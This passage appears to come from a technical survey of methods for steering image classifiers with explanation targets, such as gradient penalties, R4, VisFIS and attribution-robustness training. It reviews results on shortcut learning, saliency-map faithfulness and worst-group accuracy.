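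Reliability is also a limited measure. It is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected patch. Because these images have no labels, it doesn't measure whether the patch is in the right place, so a network that marked the same wrong spot every time would score 1.

The stress targets may help partly by showing the network roughly where the crack tip is, since stress is highest near it. Comparing them with misleading targets in the corner doesn't rule this out. A plain disc around the tip would have been a better control, because it gives the location without any physics. Some of the gain does seem to have little to do with stress, since one of the corner targets slightly improved the validation loss. Talies and colleagues think it did so by moving the network's attention off the artifacts along the crack path.

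The targets also affected how faithful the maps were. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring parts of the input step by step and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated (lower scores are better). Training with the binary target improved the score from 0.51 to 0.36, and the gradual target improved it from 0.47 to 0.31. Both misleading targets made it worse.

### Marks on features to ignore

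Marking a known shortcut is often easier than marking all the right evidence. In ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, about half of the images of harmless lesions contain a coloured patch, and networks learn to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. An annotator only has to mark the patch, and a program can mark shortcuts that are easy to recognise.

The 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues makes the gradient on marked features small at each training input. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed that this may not be enough, because the gradient can be small at every training input and large in between. For example, suppose that x₁ is a relevant feature and x₂ is the brightness of a patch, which is either 0 or 1 in every training image. A model could compute the score

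$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3$$

Its gradient with respect to x₂ is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore zero on every training image, yet changing the patch from dark to bright raises the score by 1.

Heo and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network with two inputs. The boundary between the classes ran parallel to the irrelevant axis near each training point, as the penalty required, but curved elsewhere. A strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary. But such a penalty smooths the whole network, so it also weakens the network's response to the relevant features.

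Their alternative is adversarial training that changes only the marked features. In the example, this would penalise the model for responding to the patch, provided the changes in brightness are large enough.

This approach has trouble when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analysed a simple version that adds random noise instead of searching for the worst change. In their linear example, D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer exactly, and one relevant feature equals it plus an error with variance 1/K. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 50 percent with 10 irrelevant features and 10 percent with 90. The noise on separate irrelevant features cancels out in the average, so the network can still use those features collectively.

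Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone in an experiment on images that were half handwritten digit and half colour. The colour revealed the label in the training images but was misleading in the test images. Accuracy on each network's worst digit was 10.5 percent with ordinary training, 46.2 percent with the gradient penalty, 51.4 percent with adversarial changes, and 95.8 percent with both.

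Their measurements suggest why. The gradient penalty almost eliminated the gradient on the coloured half, but it also shrank the gradient on the digit, and the gradient on the coloured half was still about a quarter as large as the one on the digit. In a network trained with a variant of the adversarial method, this ratio was only 0.05, but the gradient on the coloured half was thousands of times larger than with the gradient penalty. With both methods together, the gradient on the coloured half was small both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

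Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, replaced this combination with a single explanation loss. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its objective is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

The first term is the prediction loss. The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The change ξ therefore affects only the irrelevant features, and the second term is the largest gradient on those features anywhere within distance ε of the training input.

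In the patch example, the gradient is zero at x₂ = 0 but 0.54 at 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.5, so the loss now detects the shortcut. If the radius ε is 0.5, the neighbourhoods around 0 and 1 meet at 0.5, and the loss is zero only if the score is flat between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.1, a different function could have zero loss by staying flat near both training values, yet still rise between them. A large ε is less harmful here than in ordinary adversarial training because the relevant features stay fixed.

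If the gradient on the irrelevant features is at most δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those features by a distance of r changes the score by at most δr. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), by assuming that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives. That assumption doesn't hold in general, because a small gradient can still change rapidly, but the δr bound doesn't need it. Neither bound applies outside the neighbourhood.

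Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a deep network, so they tried three approximations:

- **Random search** samples several changes to the irrelevant features and keeps the worst. It is simple and easy to run in parallel, but it almost never finds the true maximum.
- **Gradient search** moves step by step towards inputs where the gradient differs more from its original value. It usually finds worse cases than random sampling but can also miss the maximum.
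- **Interval bounds** calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible gradient in the neighbourhood, so they never underestimate the maximum.

The gradient 6x₂ − 6x₂², for x₂ between 0 and 0.1, shows how interval bounds work. The first term lies between 0 and 0.6 and the second between 0 and 0.06, so the difference lies between −0.06 and 0.6. The true maximum is 0.54. The upper bound is slightly too high because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, and in a deep network this excess builds up from layer to layer.

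The formulas that Ghitu and colleagues give for random search and interval bounds measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. A model that relied on the patch equally everywhere would have a constant gradient and go unpenalised, so an implementation should also penalise the gradient at the training input itself.

They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the network handles worst, such as harmless lesions without a patch. The results in percent were:

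| Method | Digits with added patches | Skin images with added patches | ISIC skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Heo and colleagues, combined | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| R4, random search | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| R4, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

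With interval bounds, R4 beat the earlier combination by six to eight points on three of the four datasets. On ISIC, its lead of 0.6 points was much smaller than the variation between runs. Random search did best on ISIC but was worse than the earlier method on the plant leaves. The paper's headline claim of 20 percent fewer errors is too simple, because no single version was best on every dataset.

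Interval bounds also become looser as networks get larger, and Ghitu and colleagues report no interval-bound results for ResNet-18 or the language model BERT. They tested BERT on film reviews after adding the word "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one. They inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1 percent with ordinary training, 64.7 percent with the 2017 penalty and 83.0 percent with gradient search, although the last two figures varied a lot between runs.

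### Coarse, scarce and faulty annotations

Annotators are often imprecise, and how much this matters depends on how the loss uses their marks. Rao and colleagues enlarged their object boxes by 10, 25 and 50 percent during training. The results hardly changed with the Energy loss but became steadily worse with the L1 loss, which pushes the network's explanation to cover the added background as well as the object.

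Ghitu and colleagues found that, of the four kinds of error they introduced, enlarging the masks did the most harm and shrinking them did little. Moving the masks also lowered accuracy, especially when they were large. The masks mark features to ignore, so an enlarged mask suppresses relevant features too. A developer should therefore mark shortcuts tightly and, if the loss allows it, draw generous boxes around objects.

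A small number of good annotations can be enough. In one dataset, Rao and colleagues used boxes for only 1 percent of the training images, or 25 photographs. The share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. With boxes for 10 percent of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation. Ghitu and colleagues also report that masks on 20 percent of the training examples can be enough.

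Tests with fewer masks can be misleading if the weight penalty stays fixed. When Ghitu and colleagues first reduced the number of masks and changed nothing else, the methods that also penalised large weights kept almost the same worst-group accuracy at every mask percentage. They suspect that the weight penalty explains much of the earlier methods' success. In their main comparison, they reduced the weight penalty in proportion to the number of masks, and the older methods deteriorated quickly. R4 with interval bounds, which used no weight penalty, did well until there were no masks left.

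Annotations can also be precise but incomplete. The ISIC masks cover only the coloured patches, although the photographs may contain other shortcuts. In the experiments by Heo and colleagues, the 2017 penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6 to 63.2 percent. Combining the penalty with adversarial changes gave a better balance, with 69.6 and 70.4 percent respectively. The network still missed more cancers than the ordinary one, which could easily outweigh the gain in a clinic. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to ignore one shortcut may rely more heavily on another that nobody marked.

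Using a box around an object as the target also treats the surroundings as irrelevant, even when they are useful. Rao and colleagues found that classification generally became somewhat worse as more of the attribution fell inside the boxes. For example, a rider makes a bicycle more likely in both the training and test photographs. Whether the network should use the rider depends on where the developer plans to use it. If bicycles will often appear without people there, losing a little accuracy on photographs like the training ones may be worthwhile.

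Annotators also disagree. Boyd and colleagues average the annotators' drawings and keep the regions that only a few people marked, because different people may have found different valid clues. But if half the annotators recognise a fake face by its eyes and the other half by its ears, the target gives both regions a score of 0.5, and training pushes the network to use both even though either might be enough.

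Another way to reduce the annotation work people must do is to let a model make the annotations. *Targeted Activation Penalties* (2023) takes noisy marks from a teacher model and penalises the network's internal activations in the marked regions, not its input gradients. The method still worked well despite the noise. But a teacher's mistakes are more likely than an annotator's slips to follow a pattern. If the teacher misses the same kind of shortcut in every image, the explanation loss won't discourage the network from using that shortcut.

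## Whether matching a supplied target changes what the model uses

Several researchers in the previous section found that accuracy rose after training with a supplied target. That alone doesn't show that the network started to use the features in the target. An extra loss term can also help by weakening patterns the network learned from the training data, and a meaningless target might do that just as well. A change in the saliency map doesn't show it either, because the map can move onto the object while the network keeps using the shortcut.

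### What the training data leave open

Suppose a classifier has two features, x₁, which measures the object, and x₂, the brightness of a patch. If the patch is a perfect shortcut, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. The scores x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 are then equal on all of these images and have the same prediction loss, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The data determine the sum of the two gradient components, which is how much the score changes when both features change together, but not how that sum is divided between the features.

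An explanation loss can determine the division. A penalty on the patch's gradient is zero only for the first of these three models, which is also the only one that ignores the patch in a new image where the patch and the object conflict. A better map means better behaviour here only because the models are linear, so each has the same gradient at every image.

In a deep network, the gradient at an image describes only the effect of tiny changes to that image, but removing the patch is a large change. This is how the cubic function in the previous section could rely on the patch without a penalty.

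Training data also constrain a model's gradient much less for images than for two features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so photographs vary in many fewer ways. The data therefore hardly constrain the gradient in most directions, such as brightening one pixel while darkening the next. Some of the change that an explanation loss produces can be in directions along which real images never vary, and the explanation map then changes more than the model's behaviour does.

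### Deliberately wrong targets

Training with a wrong target can test whether the target's content matters. Researchers first did this for visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models for this task often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this guessing because its training and test data have different answer frequencies. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in the training data and "yes" is more common in the test data.

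Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, were designed to make models use the image by supervising the gradients on its regions. HINT penalises a model if it ranks the regions differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region contributes more to a wrong answer than to the correct one. Both raised test accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points.

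Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with inverted targets, which gave the highest scores to the regions that people considered least important, and with random ones. The accuracies in percent were:

| Target | HINT, training data | HINT, test data | SCR, training data | SCR, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
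| From people | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| From people, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Models trained with the wrong targets did as well as models trained with the right ones. The two groups also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with about 90 percent agreement.

Shrestha and colleagues think the gains came from the drop in training accuracy. Fitting the training data less closely weakened the model's tendency to answer "no", which helps when "yes" is more common. With HINT and the human targets, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1 to 65.2 percent. On questions with numerical answers, which depend much more on looking at the right objects, it rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 percent. On a version of the dataset where each answer is as common in testing as in training,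 HINT and SCR each lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

To check this explanation, they replaced the explanation loss with a term that has no target and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this term to 1 percent of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9 percent.

This is strong evidence that the targets' content didn't produce the gains. It is weaker evidence of what a close match would do, because HINT never came near one. The rank correlation between the model's map and people's rose only from 0.01 to 0.10. Even among the questions the HINT model answered correctly, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant regions only 30 percent of the time.

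### The four objectives of VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, looked for a way of using human annotations that would fail with random ones. The inputs to their models are boxes that an object detector has found in the image, each described by a list of numbers. The annotation e indicates which boxes matter for the question. VisFIS adds four objectives to the prediction loss:

- **Sufficiency** hides the irrelevant boxes and trains the model to give the correct answer from the rest.
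- **Uncertainty** hides the relevant boxes and trains the model to give every answer the same probability.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution on the irrelevant boxes.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the whole saliency map and the annotation.

In symbols, the four losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e), y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, f(x_u)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \|\tilde{e}_u\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{e}, e)$$

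Here x_e is the input with only the relevant boxes visible and x_u the input with only the irrelevant ones. CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution U. The model's saliency map is ẽ, and ẽ_u is the part of it on irrelevant boxes. Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the annotation to change the input, without computing a saliency map. Invariance and Alignment are explanation losses like those in the previous two sections.

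The main tests used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and again changed how common each answer was in the test data. Ordinary training reached 36.8 percent there and VisFIS 43.8 percent. With random masks for all four objectives, accuracy fell to 33.3 percent, so VisFIS passed the control that HINT and SCR had failed. Ying and colleagues then gave random masks to one objective at a time and kept the correct masks for the other three:

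| Objective | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy of VisFIS when only this objective has random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |

Using random masks for Sufficiency eliminated the whole gain, partly because random masks are harmful in themselves. They often hide the object the question is about, so the model is trained to give an answer it can't work out. Using random masks for Invariance did no harm, which suggests that whatever this objective contributed didn't depend on marking the right boxes.

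Alignment is the awkward case for anyone who thinks that constraining a map never changes behaviour. Random targets for it cost 4.2 points, and correct targets gave the largest gain of any single objective, 4.8 points. (When they used Alignment alone, the saliency method was expected gradients. VisFIS as a whole uses input gradients.)

Some of Sufficiency's benefit also came from hiding boxes, regardless of which ones. When Ying and colleagues hid a different random selection each time an example came up, accuracy rose to 39.1 percent. This achieved a little over half of Sufficiency's gain without any annotations.

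The most accurate models didn't have the most plausible maps. The average rank correlation between the models' maps and the annotations was 0.37 with Alignment alone, 0.29 with ordinary training, and 0.23 with VisFIS. Ying and colleagues explain the weak link between plausibility and accuracy in terms of faithfulness, which they measured by hiding or keeping the highest-scoring boxes and seeing how the model's confidence changed. Across four million predictions, when the map was very faithful, the answer was correct about 90 percent of the time if the map was also very plausible and about 12.5 percent of the time if it was implausible. When the map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These are only correlations, and a hard question could easily produce both a wrong answer and an implausible map.

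### Targets that point to missing evidence

An annotation that correctly describes the photograph may not match the model's input, because the detector in this kind of model can miss an object or mistake it for something else. If a person marks a cow where the detector has found only a fence, the explanation loss pushes the model to use the fence.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that this was the usual situation. Only 30 percent of the training questions they used from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, came with correct descriptions of all the relevant objects. Researchers normally count a detected box as relevant if it overlaps enough with the marked area. This method selected an average of 5.4 boxes per question, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

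They added the missing objects to the training inputs, corrected the wrong descriptions, and gave the explanation losses targets that matched in content as well as position. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method gained over a model trained on the same inputs without a target. The test questions again had different common answers, and each came with the information needed to answer it.

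| Method | Uncorrected inputs and targets | Corrected inputs and targets |
|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Aligning attention weights | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |

So bad targets caused some of the earlier disappointing results with supplied targets. But the corrections relied on GQA's unusually detailed annotations. Reich and Schultz tried the same approach on a dataset with human heat maps and found no consistent benefit. That dataset's questions need more common sense, and it is less clear which objects contain the answer.

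### Better predictions without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, 2019) initially assumed that if a model generalises well, its saliency map will highlight the right part of the image. They expected training with masks to improve both generalisation and the map, but it often improved only one.

The experiments used two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources. In the training data, 90 percent of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test data 90 percent came from the other. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because networks tend to recognise the source from the shoulders. The second task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front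 to back or from back to front, and the masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around the pneumonia.

Besides ordinary training, they tried these methods:

- Masked training shows the network only images in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- Activation matching shows it the full image and penalises any difference between its internal activations for the full and the masked image.
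- The 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues treats everything outside the mask as irrelevant.
- GradMask does the same but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

The table gives the AUC on full test images and the overlap between the mask and the brightest part of the input-gradient map (1 is a perfect overlap). The test data reversed the shortcut, so an AUC below 0.5 means the network followed it.

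| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. Activation matching had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training.

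The masked networks never saw an intact shoulder during training, so they couldn't have learned to use shoulders as a sign of disease. But when they were given full X-rays, their maps highlighted the shoulders even more than the ordinary networks' maps did. Viviano and colleagues suggest that patterns the network learned to detect inside the mask also occur outside it. The map may correctly show that the network is sensitive to the shoulder in that image, but it isn't evidence that the network learned to use the shoulder as a shortcut.

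They conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. That seems right for these tasks, but the pneumonia maps were poor under every method, with an overlap of 0.17 at best, so the experiment can't show what effect a good map would have. The masked networks also varied a lot between runs. In a third, artificial task, where the network counted crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner, better maps did correlate with better predictions.

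### Three planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset that lets them measure directly how much a network relies on the object and how much on the shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, at a random position on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The network has to choose between ten types of clothing. In three versions of the dataset, something else in the image also predicts the answer:

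- **Patch:** the colour of a square in the upper left corner matches the type of clothing.
- **Background:** the subject of the photograph matches it, so that most shirts might appear in front of ships, for example.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image matches it.

The shortcut gives the right answer in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images, but in only 10 percent of the main test images, which is chance level for ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet18 (a standard convolutional network) from scratch and a ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the four VisFIS objectives separately and together, using the exact outline of the clothing as the target. The details below are for ResNet18. The transformer had less room for improvement but showed the same overall pattern.

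Sufficiency, which adds a view of the object on a plain background to the ordinary training images, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points. But Invariance and Alignment increased the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 points on average, much more than Sufficiency did. Uncertainty rarely improved either measure.

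The averages include many cases with little to correct. No objective made a notable difference when the images had no shortcut, and the gains were small when the shortcut was weak. This is partly why the averages look so modest next to the gains from the 2017 penalty on digits with a grey square, which indicated the digit in every training image.

The weight of the explanation loss may be another reason. Dembinsky and colleagues tried values of λ up to 1, and at that scale the Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, especially for the transformer. That is well below the range Ross recommends. But Dembinsky and colleagues report that even small values of λ changed the maps and that larger values added little.

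They also tested each trained network on images with only the object and images with only the shortcut. A network that has stopped relying on the shortcut should do better on the object-only images and worse on the shortcut-only ones. Ordinary networks relied mostly on the patch, even when it indicated the correct class only half the time. Sufficiency shifted networks towards the object most reliably, particularly for patches and strong background shortcuts. The shifts from Invariance and Alignment were generally smaller and less consistent.

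The benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when they were combined. The combination helped in some of the patch settings, but often with a comparatively large drop in accuracy on images where the shortcut still held. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the objectives interfere with one another, though they reused the weights that had worked best for each objective separately instead of tuning them for the combination.

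### Why colour was harder

Keeping only the object's pixels removes a patch completely and a background almost completely, but it doesn't remove a tint, which also colours the object. A network trained on those pixels can still predict the answer from their colour, so Sufficiency had a weaker and less regular effect on colour shortcuts.

A target for the attribution map has the same problem, because an outline shows where the evidence should be but not which property of those pixels should count. If a network identifies the tint from the pixels of the shirt, all its attribution can lie inside the shirt, and the explanation loss will be low even though the network ignores the shape. Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency on colour than on patches, mainly because Sufficiency did worse on colour.

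### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

Training used only input gradients, but Dembinsky and colleagues examined the trained networks with six saliency methods. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use derivatives. The other three change the image and observe the output. Occlusion covers one square at a time, while LIME and SHAP hide many random combinations of regions and fit a simple linear model to the results. Attribution inside the object rose consistently under the three gradient methods, but the increase was smaller and less reliable under the other three. If the networks had come to rely on the object as much as the gradient maps suggested, covering the object and covering the shortcut should have revealed the same shift.

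To measure faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of their scores, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

On the strongest patch shortcut, the combined objective raised accuracy. The network did better on the object alone and worse on the patch alone, and the maps moved to the object, but faithfulness fell for the saliency methods generally. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour. For example, suppose an ordinary network gets 90 percent of its evidence from the patch, and its map gives the patch 90 percent of the attribution. After training, the network gets 60 percent of its evidence from the patch, but the map gives the patch only 20 percent. The network has improved, but the map now reflects what it uses less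 accurately. Removing the highest-scoring pixels takes away the object first and leaves the patch, which still drives most of the prediction.

This also means high faithfulness isn't a sign of a good model. The ordinary network's map was faithful because it correctly highlighted the patch.

On the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency also lowered faithfulness for all six methods, even though it improved accuracy and reliance on the object. The same explanation fits less well here because Sufficiency does not constrain the map. Faithfulness may have fallen because a network trained on cut-out objects is better at keeping its prediction when pixels are missing, so more pixels must be removed before the prediction changes, even when the most important ones go first.

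### Masking the input instead of constraining the map

The two-feature example at the start of this section shows why masking can be more effective. In an image with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the correct score is 1. Setting x₂ to 0 removes the patch, and the correct score is still 1, but the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 now give 1, 0 and 0.5, so the ordinary prediction loss favours the first model. Masking tests the effect of this large change directly, whereas an explanation loss relies on a derivative to estimate it. Masking also avoids the second differentiation that makes explanation losses slow.

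Masked images should supplement the full images, not replace them. In the pneumonia experiment, Viviano and colleagues also trained networks on data without the planted shortcut. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, but training only on masked images gave 0.50, no better than guessing. GradMask and the 2017 penalty both reached 0.75, almost as high as ordinary training. Dembinsky and colleagues added masked images to the full ones and saw no noteworthy change in accuracy when there was no shortcut to remove.

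How the developer replaces the hidden part also matters. Ying and colleagues compared several replacements in a model with both Sufficiency and Alignment. Validation accuracy was 70.7 percent when they filled the hidden boxes with the value −1, and 46.1 percent when they shuffled the boxes' values. A hole in the shape of the object can also reveal what the object is, so for Uncertainty, Dembinsky and colleagues covered the clothing with a circle.

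Targets for the map can still help. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves say so for targets that reflect the cause of the label, and they cite the crack-tip network of Talies and colleagues, whose targets came from the physical stress. The Alignment results of Ying and colleagues and the corrected targets of Reich and Schultz also suggest that targets can help. The loss matters too. The R4 method of Ghitu and colleagues covers some of the larger changes that an ordinary gradient misses, and Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test a loss of this kind. For a developer with object outlines, masking is the better first choice if the shortcut is strong and lies outside the object. If the shortcut is mixed into the object, as a tint is, neither masking nor matching a target map is reliable.

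In either case, the developer needs test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Ying and colleagues looked for a substitute for such images. They measured how well models answered with only the relevant boxes visible, how uncertain they were with only the irrelevant boxes visible, and how little their answers changed when irrelevant boxes appeared or disappeared. Across about a hundred models, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted test data. Combining ordinary test accuracy with all three measures did not improve the correlation, which was 0.85.

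## Using the explanation of the unperturbed input as the target

A developer who has no annotations can use the network's own map for an unperturbed image as the target for slightly changed copies of it. The goal is attribution robustness, so the explanation loss depends only on whether the map keeps highlighting the same features, whichever features those are.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the objective for one image is

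$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} d\big(\xi(f_\theta, x+\delta, y),\; \xi(f_\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where δ is the perturbation and ε is its largest allowed size. A training step has three stages:

1. Compute the map for the clean image.
2. Search for the perturbation that changes the map the most. The search starts at a random point near the image and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the distance between the two maps. Whenever it leaves the allowed range, it returns to the nearest point inside.
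3. Keep that perturbation fixed and update the weights to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the distance.

The random start matters because the distance is zero, its minimum, at the clean image. For a smooth distance such as the squared error, the derivative is also zero there and gives the search no direction.

### A target that moves

The explanation map of the unperturbed input (the clean map) depends on the network's weights, so every update also changes the target. Within an update, the developer can differentiate the distance between the clean and perturbed maps through both, or treat the clean map as a constant.

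For example, suppose a model has one input x and the score wx + cx²/2, so its input gradient is w + cx. If w = c = 1 and the clean input is 1, the clean map is 2. The inputs 1.1 and 0.9 have maps of 2.1 and 1.9, which are equally far from the clean map, so the search could return either input. The table shows the result of one gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the squared difference, ignoring the prediction loss.

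| Perturbed input | Clean map during the update | New w | New c | New clean map | New gap between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Differentiated | 1 | 0.998 | 1.998 | 0.0998 |
| 0.9 | Differentiated | 1 | 0.998 | 1.998 | 0.0998 |
| 1.1 | Held fixed | 0.98 | 0.978 | 1.958 | 0.0978 |
| 0.9 | Held fixed | 1.02 | 1.018 | 2.038 | 0.1018 |

Only c makes the gradient vary with the input, and differentiating through both maps changes only c. If the clean map is held fixed, the update pulls the perturbed map towards the old value of 2. This also changes w, which shifts both maps equally. For the perturbed input 0.9, the update raises c, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.1018. The fixed-target updates for perturbations on either side of the clean input average to the correct update, so the error matters less if the search returns both about equally often.

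Holding the target fixed within a training step saves the time and memory of differentiating through the clean map. The target still changes between steps, because each step computes a new clean map from the updated weights. To keep the target constant throughout training, the developer needs a separate, frozen copy of the network.

### Why ReLU networks hamper the search

The search depends on the map's derivative with respect to the input. In a ReLU network, the input gradient is constant around almost every input (see the second section), so this derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. The weight update still works because the input gradient varies with the weights.

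*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by training with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept ReLU but explained the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the raw score. The gradient of this logarithm mixes the gradients of all the class scores in proportions that depend on the probabilities, which change with the input. With only two classes, this gradient changes only in size until a ReLU switches on or off, so a distance that ignores size, such as the cosine loss, still gives the search no gradient to follow.

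### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen and colleagues proposed the first training method of this kind in 2019. For one training image, they minimise

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big)$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss and N(x, ε) is the set of images within ε of x. The integrated gradients run from the clean image x, rather than a black image, to the perturbed image x′. They explain the loss rather than a class score, so each pixel's score is its contribution to the change in the loss. The function s combines these scores into one number.

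This objective does not subtract one map from another. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) treats the integrated gradients from x to x′ as equal to the difference between the two images' ordinary maps, but in general they are not equal. For the function x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0), a clean input of (1, 1) and a perturbed input of (1, 2), the ordinary maps are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), so they differ by (0.5, 0.5). The integrated gradients from the clean to the perturbed input are (0, 1), because only the second feature changed. Both results sum to 1, the change in the output, but they divide it differently between the two features.

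The distinction affects what training penalises. For a small perturbation, each pixel's score is roughly its change multiplied by the gradient of the loss, so the objective mainly penalises large gradients. It does so even when the gradients are the same everywhere, as with a linear class score, whose map is perfectly stable. Chen and colleagues show that a one-step approximation of the integral turns their objective into Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 gradient penalty.

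If s adds up the scores and λ is 1, the objective becomes ordinary adversarial training. The integrated gradients sum to the change in the loss, so

$$\ell(x, y) + \max_{x'} \big[\ell(x', y) - \ell(x, y)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x', y)$$

Since positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum, Chen and colleagues use the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute values. They call this version IG-NORM. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, is adversarial training with the 1-norm as an extra term:

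$$\max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \Big\{ \ell(x', y) + \beta \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big\|_1 \Big\}$$

Training takes a lot of computation. On the MNIST digits, each search took 40 steps and approximated the integral with 10 gradients at every step. The weight update used another 50 gradients, for a total of about 450 per training step, and the method also has to differentiate through them.

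To test attribution robustness, the researchers attacked the trained networks' maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. The table shows the average top-k intersection in percent, where k is 1,000 for flowers and 100 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 46.6 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
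| Traffic signs | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Flowers | 8.1 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.3 |

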